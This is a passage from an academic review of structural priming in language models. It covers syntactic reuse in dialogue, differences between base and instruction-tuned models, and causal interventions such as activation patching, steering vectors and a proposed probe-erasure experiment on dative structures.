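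The hand-labelled completions cannot settle this question. Each combination of model, prime and condition had only 100, whereas the published test statistics imply that each rate after a dative prime in the table is based on about 1,000. In the hand-labelled set, the models wrote more PO sentences after an unrelated PO prime than with no prime, but the difference was significant only in Phi-2 (22% against 6%). There was no significant effect for DO. Pucci and colleagues compared these completions only with the no-prime and non-dative baselines. Even with the opposite dative as the baseline, a sample of 100 would detect a seven-point difference only about one time in five.

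The DO results are therefore better evidence of structural priming in written text. A DO sentence has no preposition for the model to copy from the prime, and between 83% and 94% of the classifier's DO labels were correct. The classifier missed around 40% of the real DO sentences, which should mainly make the effect look weaker. The increase from 4.3% to 9.0% after a DO prime is small in absolute terms, but copied function words or mistaken labels can't easily explain it.

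### Model replies in human conversations

Template sentences are a poor guide to how models behave in conversation. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, compared models with people in the same dialogues. They took conversations between two people and had a model write one speaker's turns from the sixth turn onward, so that each model reply could be compared with the original speaker's reply at that point.

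Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, used these replies to measure the reuse of sentence structure. The data cover 707 short English dialogues and sixteen Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Half are base models, and the other half are the same models after further training to follow instructions. After exclusions, 1,901 positions remained for each model.

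A parser broke every turn into grammatical rules. "The reader reviewed the paper", for example, contains the rule that a verb phrase can consist of a past-tense verb and a noun phrase. Eberstadt checked whether each rule in a human turn also appeared in the reply. This method covers over a thousand rules, far more than a test of datives, and does not require the researcher to choose a structure in advance.

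All eight instruction-tuned models reused more rules in total from the preceding turn than the people they replaced, with odds 1.5 to 2.2 times as high. They also reused more than their base versions did. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the reply contained 16.3% of the rules in the preceding turn before instruction tuning and 25.7% after it.

A long and varied reply contains more rules, however, so more of them will match the preceding turn by chance. If the preceding turn has ten rules, a short reply with five rules might share two of them, and a long reply with fifteen might share four. The long reply has twice the overlap, but only 27% of its rules match, compared with 40% for the short one. Conditional reuse corrects for this by measuring how likely a reply is to contain a rule from the preceding turn, given the number of different rules in the reply.

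On that measure, the order reversed, and the odds that an instruction-tuned model reused a rule were about 40% lower than for its base version. The odds for every base model were 2.0 to 2.5 times those for the human speakers. Five of the instruction-tuned models exceeded the human speakers by less, and the other three did not differ significantly from them. Instruction-tuned models also overlapped more than base models with turns from unrelated conversations, as one would expect if their replies simply contained more structure.

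Only conditional reuse is evidence about whether the preceding turn affected the structure of the reply, because a long reply could have a large total overlap with a turn the model had never read. Conditional reuse is still weak causal evidence, and Eberstadt treats the estimates as descriptive, because the model reads the turn before it writes the reply, so the turn could also affect how much structure the reply contains.

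The comparison with unrelated turns also cannot separate priming from the effect of a shared topic. All sixteen models shared more rules with the turn they answered than with an unrelated one, with odds 2.0 to 4.3 times as high. But Eberstadt compared the same reply with both turns, and the model had never read the unrelated one, whereas Pucci and colleagues changed the prime and had the model write again. The real preceding turn shares a topic and often words with the reply, and people talking about the same thing tend to use similar constructions. The difference was larger for rare rules, which resembles the inverse frequency effect, but rare rules may be tied more closely to particular topics.

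### Two models in conversation

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, controlled for topic by using the same question, "What makes a day a good day?", in every conversation. They created 17 versions of GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model from 2024, by instructing each to use a different style of language, and paired every version with every other. After they removed conversations that got stuck in repeating patterns, 124 remained.

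The study took the rules in the last 49% of each conversation and checked whether the other speaker had used them in the first 49%. The baseline was how often the same rules appeared in the first part of an unrelated conversation. The odds of a rule recurring were about 22% higher within a conversation than in the baseline (a log-odds coefficient of 0.198). In 650 telephone conversations between people, the coefficient was 0.228.

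Kandra and colleagues then generated over 500 conversations between two of the versions and found that their use of rules became steadily more similar. This second result is easier to explain without adaptation, because both versions could have drifted back towards GPT-4o's usual style as the conversation moved further from their instructions. The comparison between conversations is less open to that objection, since such a drift would also make speakers in *different* conversations more alike.

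They avoid calling the effect priming. Human priming is usually short-lived on their account, while a language model can consult the exact words of a long conversation. The study shows that the models' syntax adapts to a partner, but it does not separate a response to structure from a response to phrases that happen to carry it. (Removing structures with identical words reduces that problem.)

### Base and instruction-tuned models

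Eberstadt's reversal means we can't safely say that instruction tuning simply strengthens or weakens priming. Blevins and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally adapted less than base models to the other speaker's style, for instance in the length of their replies, but repeated names from the previous turn more often. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that the model adapted to its users' function words and other features of style far more than people adapt to each other, while users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they would to another person.

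Repeated words are easier to control than style. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, tested 15 base and instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model classified words as living or nonliving, and each word reappeared three times with up to 15 other words in between. In the other task, the model completed sentences with words that had already appeared as answers. Both tasks scored probabilities rather than free text, and neither tested sentence structure.

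All seven base models benefited strongly from repetition, however many items came in between. Most of the eight instruction-tuned models benefited less, and the benefit faded with distance. In the classification task, repetition eventually hurt two of them, Mistral-Instruct and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. People fell between the two groups. Their benefit also faded with distance, but repetition never hurt them.

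These results, together with the lower conditional reuse, suggest that instruction tuning weakens the influence of recent text on what a model writes next. It does not remove structural priming, since ChatGPT and Vicuna, which were both further trained for conversation, showed it clearly in their completions. A direct test would give base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model the same dative stems to complete, but no experiment here does this.

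Ren and Wang also looked for the source of the word-repetition effect inside the models. They ranked the attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, by how well their attention to earlier occurrences of a word predicted the benefit from repeating it, and switched off the top ten. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, the benefit fell from 6.89 to 2.62 in log-probability units, while switching off randomly chosen heads left it at 6.12. In the instruction-tuned version, switching off the top ten barely changed the benefit, from 2.05 to 1.97. The base model's response to a repeated word therefore depends on those heads, though its response to a repeated structure may not depend on the same ones.

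## Changing the representation directly

Most structural priming experiments only infer the model's states between prime and target. In an internal intervention, the researcher changes a state inside the model, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the output with an unaltered run's. Ren and Wang switched off attention heads and measured the word-repetition effect again to find which parts of the model it depends on.

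### Copying a state from another run

Activation patching takes the new state from a real run of the same model. To find where a model stores the number of the subject in "The doctor near the cars", a researcher runs the model on that text and on "The doctors near the cars", and saves the states from the second run. She then runs the first text again, replaces the state at one place with the saved one, and lets the later layers recompute. If the model now prefers "observe" to "observes", the state at that place carried the subject's number and the model used it.

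Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, applied the method to neurons, the single numbers that make up a model's states. They translated a set of English sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish and measured how far a model preferred the wrong verb form:

$$y=\frac{P(\text{observe}\mid\text{The doctor near the cars})}{P(\text{observes}\mid\text{The doctor near the cars})}$$

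They gave one neuron the value it takes when the subject is plural, left the others unchanged, and calculated the relative change in $y$. If $y$ rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the neuron's effect is 0.25. They did this for multilingual BERT and for the smallest XGLM, which has 25,600 neurons.

For each sentence type and language, Mueller and colleagues listed the 30 neurons with the largest effects, then counted how many neurons each pair of lists shared. Two random lists of 30 from XGLM would share 0.035 neurons on average. In XGLM, the overlap between languages was significant for every sentence type, and the shared neurons barely overlapped with those that tracked frequent word pairs or plausible meanings. But the overlap was much lower between languages than between sentence types in one language, so most agreement neurons were specific to one language. In multilingual BERT, most of the overlaps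 between languages were not significant. The languages are mostly close relatives, which favours sharing.

Their results for multilingual BERT also show how an output test can miss something a model encodes. Changing every neuron is equivalent to changing the prompt, and this had almost no effect for subjects next to their verbs. Changing a well-chosen subset raised $y$ about 340-fold, because many of the remaining neurons have weak opposite effects. No real sentence produces that combination of activations, so the figure does not describe the model's ordinary behaviour. But it suggests that the biased priming Sinclair and colleagues found in BERT is poor evidence about what BERT encodes.

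Researchers can also patch whole attention heads. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that a few heads in late layers carry number agreement in the Pythia models, and that the leading head often accounts for more than half the effect. But no model had the same top three heads at training steps 2,000 and 143,000. In the one-billion-parameter model, two heads in layer 15 accounted for nearly all of the effect early in training, and a head in layer 13 later became the most important. Knowing where a mechanism is in one model therefore gives researchers little help in finding it in another.

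### Moving a state along a direction

A researcher who suspects that a property matters can change just the part of the state that encodes it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) did this for relative clauses in BERT. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" must agree with "skater", which is outside the relative clause, not with the nearer "officers". A model that wrongly treats the verb as part of the clause should prefer "are".

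As in amnesic probing, they trained one linear classifier after another, here to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them, until they had eight directions. The training sentences were all in the past tense, where English verbs rarely show number, so that the directions would not pick up agreement itself. Then they hid the verb in a test sentence, ran BERT up to one layer, and altered the state at the hidden position:

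$$h^{\pm}=h_N\pm\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{8}|c_k|\,w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is one of the eight directions, $c_k$ is the state's coordinate along it, and $h_N$ is the state with all eight directions removed. All eight classifiers place the verb inside the clause with the plus sign and outside it with the minus sign. The factor $\alpha$, set to 4, exaggerates the change. For example, if a verb outside the clause has a coordinate of −0.5, it becomes +2 with the plus sign and −2 with the minus sign.

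In the 12-layer version of BERT, the probability of the wrong verb form was 8% before any intervention. Moving the verb "inside" the clause raised this probability by up to 14 percentage points. Moving the verb further "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little room to improve. For sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the drop reached 16 points. The intervention made no significant difference in sentences without relative clauses, or when both nouns had the same number. Random directions did not produce the pattern.

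The effects appeared only in the middle layers, five to eight, although probes could detect relative clauses accurately in every layer. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also changed agreement in sentences with other types, though less strongly. Prasad and colleagues had used the same sentence templates with LSTMs and could not show that training gave the models a general category of relative clause. For BERT, at least, the intervention gives fairly direct evidence of a general category, as well as of representations specific to each type.

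### Features shared across languages

Both methods so far start from a property that the researcher has in mind. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from a model's states, such that a few of them are enough to approximate any one state:

$$x=b+\sum_i f_i\,v_i+\varepsilon$$

The $v_i$ are the learned directions, usually called features, and $f_i$ is how active each feature is. Most $f_i$ are zero. The term $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the approximation error. To ablate a feature, or switch it off, the researcher sets its $f_i$ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

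Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained autoencoders on the middle layer of two models: Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya 23 8B, built for 23 languages. They also trained a probe for each grammatical concept in each language, such as tense in German, and found the 32 autoencoder features with the most influence on each probe. For a given concept, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

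When Brinkmann and colleagues switched off every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama probes fell to 61%, which is close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%. These figures describe the probes, not what Llama predicts. Some loss of accuracy was bound to follow, because they had selected the features for their influence on the probes.

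Their translation experiment is better evidence about the model itself. The researchers raised the activity of one feature, such as the one for past tense, while Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. Raising a single feature often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and rarely changed the other two. The method did not work for every concept, and some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the text.

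Tense, number and gender are properties of words, whereas priming concerns how a sentence arranges its phrases. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) comes closer. In one of its examples, a model translates "I saw the green car" into French and has got as far as "J'ai vu la", so the next word should be the noun "voiture". In a second run it translates "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, which puts the adjective first. The experiment copies the state of one layer from the Dutch run into the French one and looks at the next word:

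| Layer copied in Llama 3 8B | Most likely next word | What now comes from the Dutch run |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 14 | voiture (French, "car") | nothing |
| From layer 14 | verte (French, "green") | word order |
| From layer 17 | groene (Dutch, "green") | word order and language |
| From layer 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | word order, language and content |

With "verte", the model has adopted the Dutch word order while still writing French. In eight of the nine combinations of model and construction, word order became fixed first, then language, then content. The effect on word order alone was usually modest, and negligible in mGPT, the smallest of the three models. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a single attention head could shift the word order with little preference for either language.

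This looks like a choice of structure that does not depend on the language. However, the copied state may encode only that an adjective comes next, which would be a shared word class rather than a shared structure for the noun phrase.

### Damage and unnatural states

An intervention can change the output for reasons unrelated to the property being tested, for example by putting the model in a state it would not compute on its own. Ravfogel and colleagues multiplied the relevant coordinates by four, and Brinkmann and colleagues had to push features well beyond the values they observed in ordinary text, which sometimes made the model generate nonsense. Patching reduces this risk because every copied value comes from a real prompt, but combining one neuron's value from a plural prompt with 25,599 values from a singular prompt still creates a state that no sentence produces.

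The other risk is that an edit removes more than intended. When amnesic probing erased dependency relations from BERT, it also destroyed almost everything else in the representations. Even small edits affect related properties. In Brinkmann and colleagues' analysis, singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6% of their features, presumably because many languages mark both with one ending.

The usual control for damage is to intervene on random directions, as Ravfogel and colleagues did. A second check is whether the model's behavior changes only where the grammar requires it. An intervention that raises errors everywhere has probably just damaged the model. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or in a form that linear methods cannot capture.

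### Prediction error or copying

These tools let researchers investigate which mechanism carries priming from prime to target when the weights are fixed. Zhou and colleagues studied this question through behaviour in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* Psychologists have argued that the inverse frequency effect requires learning from prediction error. Zhou and colleagues reason that if a model shows the effect with fixed weights, it must compute something like an error signal while it reads the prime.

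They took datives with 22 verbs from Prime-LM and measured each verb's PO preference, the average normalised probability of its PO sentences without a prime. A DO prime should be surprising when its verb prefers PO, and should then move the model further towards DO. A PO prime with such a verb should be less surprising and move the model less towards PO. Both predictions mean that the PO share of the targets, plotted against the prime verb's PO preference, should slope downwards across the 22 verbs.

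They first checked the test on a case where the mechanism is known, fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on a single prime, which adjusts the weights according to prediction error. Both lines sloped downwards, but only the one for DO primes did so clearly. Then they put the prime in front of the target instead, using 92,400 prime-target pairs without shared content words. A second version of the data replaced the recipient with a pronoun, as in "gave him a book". An asterisk marks slopes that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

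| Model | PO prime, pronoun | DO prime, pronoun | PO prime, noun | DO prime, noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.011 | −0.007 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.013 | −0.026 | −0.023 | −0.035 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.011 | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.020 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.020 | −0.086* | −0.026 | −0.111 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −0.012 | −0.095* | −0.013 | −0.102 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.059* | −0.099* | −0.066 | −0.177* |
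| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.078* | −0.078* | −0.064 | −0.145* |

All the models showed ordinary priming, but only the larger ones showed the inverse frequency effect. A slope of −0.099 means that the PO share after a DO prime would be about ten points lower for a verb that always prefers PO than for one that never does. For comparison, the gap between PO and DO primes in the same model is about 18 points. (The intervals that Zhou and colleagues label 95% are as wide as 99% intervals would be, given their standard errors, so the evidence is slightly stronger than they present it.)

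Inferring an error signal from this pattern is less secure because it assumes that only error-driven learning can produce the effect. Here too, the models may have learned the pattern from human text. Each line is also based on only 22 verbs, and the models differ in training data as well as size. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural.

The main rival account is copying. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues identified in 2022. These are pairs of attention heads that complete a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, they raise the probability of B. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads emerge at the point in training when in-context learning improves sharply.

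Word copying alone cannot explain priming between sentences that share no words, but a similar mechanism could match word classes or roles. Pucci and colleagues leave open whether models repeat word sequences, higher-level patterns or both. Zhou and colleagues define in-context learning broadly, as a tendency to favour text that resembles the context, which also covers copying. The copying and in-context learning accounts therefore differ mainly over whether prediction error determines how strong this tendency is.

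### Intervening during priming

In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou and colleagues went on to replace the prime with a vector. They gave three Llama models a series of sentences with one verb and one structure, such as PO sentences with "send", and saved the state at the verb of the last sentence. They averaged the states from ten such series to get one steering vector, then added it to the state at the verb of a new dative sentence that had no prime.

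In Llama 2 13B, vectors from layer 10 did not work reliably, and PO and DO vectors often shifted the model's preference in the same direction. From layer 15 onwards, PO vectors raised the PO preference and DO vectors lowered it for all 22 verbs. Changing the model's internal state directly thus had the effect that a prime normally has.

It is less certain what the vector encodes. It comes from the point just before the model chooses a structure, so it may mainly encode whether a thing or a person comes next. In that case, it would resemble the network that tracks only how the previous sentence ended.

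The steering vectors produced no inverse frequency effect. Vectors from verbs that prefer PO pushed the target more towards PO, the opposite of what prediction error would do. When the researchers located the verb's preference in the vector and reversed it, this relationship also reversed, so the preference has a causal role. They could also find and edit a quantity resembling an error signal, but the model did not use it when they added an unedited vector. They suggest that the vector captures something like residual activation but not the part that resembles learning. The procedure may also be responsible, because the state they saved belongs to the verb itself, and adding it partly adds that verb and its preferences.

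Ding patched the prime instead of replacing it. His primes were the sentences with an abandoned object reading, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A comma after "hunted" prevents a model from taking "the deer" as its object. Ding copied the states of "the deer" at every layer from the version with the comma into the version without it, then ran the model on the target and measured how much of the priming remained. He did the same with the states of "ran into the woods". He subtracted the effect of the comma itself using a matching pair of sentences with verbs like "slept", which cannot take an object.

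| Model | Priming left after replacing "the deer" | Priming left after replacing "ran into the woods" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 65% | 85% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 50% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 134% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 28% | 103% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1% | 194% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 189% |

In the two largest models, almost the entire effect depended on the states of two words, which the model had computed before it reached the correction. Replacing those states only in the upper half of the network made no difference in Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B, so the target draws on the lower and middle layers. Copying in states of the same words from another context, where they were still an object, left 70 to 111% of the priming in the seven models tested, so the reading of the noun phrase matters, rather than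 replacement itself.

The figures above 100% reflect the surprise at "ran", which has an effect opposite to the object priming. The states of "ran into the woods" carry that effect, so replacing them strengthens the object priming. To test whether prediction error drives this adaptation towards the corrected reading, Ding kept the prime identical up to "the deer" and varied only what followed. This controls the rest of the prime far better than comparing across verbs. More surprising continuations led to more adaptation in three of five models, and he had predicted no effect in the other two. Residual activation and error-driven adaptation may both occur in a model with fixed weights, carried by different words of the same prime.

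In Ding's study, a linear probe could tell object from subject noun phrases with 96 to 99% accuracy, even after a comma. But in only three of seven models, shifting the states along one direction that separates the two removed more priming than shifting them along random directions. The models use the noun phrase's role but encode it in more than one direction, which matters for any attempt to isolate a structure.

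### Erasing the dative direction

Neither study combines a probe for PO and DO with an ordinary test of dative priming. An experiment could do this with existing methods to test whether the information a probe detects also produces the priming.

The researcher first trains a probe to distinguish PO from DO primes by the model's internal states, with different verbs for training and testing. The data need to include PO primes that end with a thing, like "The cowboy sends a parcel to the factory", and non-dative sentences with a preposition, such as "The cowboy left a parcel in the factory". Otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting any preposition or a person at the end of the sentence.

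Next she erases the direction $w$ that the probe uses, scaled to length 1, from the states of the prime:

$$h'=h-\big(w^{T}(h-\mu)\big)\,w$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the average PO state and the average DO state. Every altered state then sits halfway between the two structures along $w$ and keeps its other coordinates. The midpoint is a safer choice than zero, which may be far from any value the model produces. As in amnesic probing, she trains a new probe on the result and repeats the step until no probe succeeds. She does this at every layer, since later layers could otherwise rebuild the distinction from the words of the prime. The target's own states stay as they are, because the model needs them to process the target.

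Finally, she measures priming again, as the sum of PE(PO) and PE(DO), on targets that share no words with their primes. Suppose the sum is 0.98 before the intervention, 0.15 after she erases the probe's directions, and 0.93 if she instead erases the same number of random directions. Erasing the probe's directions then reduces priming by 0.78 more than erasing random ones, which is about 80% of the original 0.98.

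If erasing the direction removes priming, the states that the probe reads also carry the effect, and the causal argument no longer depends on inference alone. The researcher would still have to show that the prime keeps its other influences, such as raising the probability of related words. A stricter test reverses the direction instead of erasing it. If a PO prime with reversed states makes a DO target more likely, damage is an unlikely explanation, because it can weaken priming but should not reverse it.

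If priming persists after erasure, the probe may have found information that the model does not use, as in the outer layers of BERT. The model may also hold a second copy in a form that linear probes miss. To check, a researcher can replace the whole state of the PO prime with that of its DO counterpart. If full replacement removes priming and erasure does not, the state contains the relevant information but the probe failed to capture it. Ding's result for single directions makes this outcome likely, at least on a first attempt.

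Priming might also disappear for targets that share no words with the prime but survive where the target repeats "to" or the verb. This would mean that structure and repetition produce priming by separate routes, and that many published priming effects mix the two. In a base model, switching off the heads that Ren and Wang identified should then weaken repetition and leave priming between sentences without shared words mostly intact.

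The same procedure can test whether languages share a structure. The researcher finds the PO/DO directions from Dutch primes only, erases them from English primes, and measures priming on English targets. No Dutch appears in that test, so a learned association between Dutch and English sentences cannot affect the result. If both languages use one representation, the Dutch directions should remove about as much priming as directions learned from English. If the languages have separate but linked representations, erasing the Dutch directions from English primes should leave English priming intact, while erasing them from Dutch primes should sharply reduce priming from Dutch to English.

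A partial loss is more likely than either extreme, because directions for one type of relative clause worked only partly on others and most agreement neurons in XGLM were specific to one language. The size of the loss would then be the useful measurement. Bilingual models like those of Arnett and colleagues offer a baseline, because the researcher can repeat the procedure on a copy saved before any training on Dutch. Any loss that the "Dutch" directions cause there must come from spelling, length or word position, and she can subtract it. Dutch and English datives are also so alike that a shared direction might encode little more than whether the thing or the person comes first. Greek and English passives would be a harder test because they differ in form.
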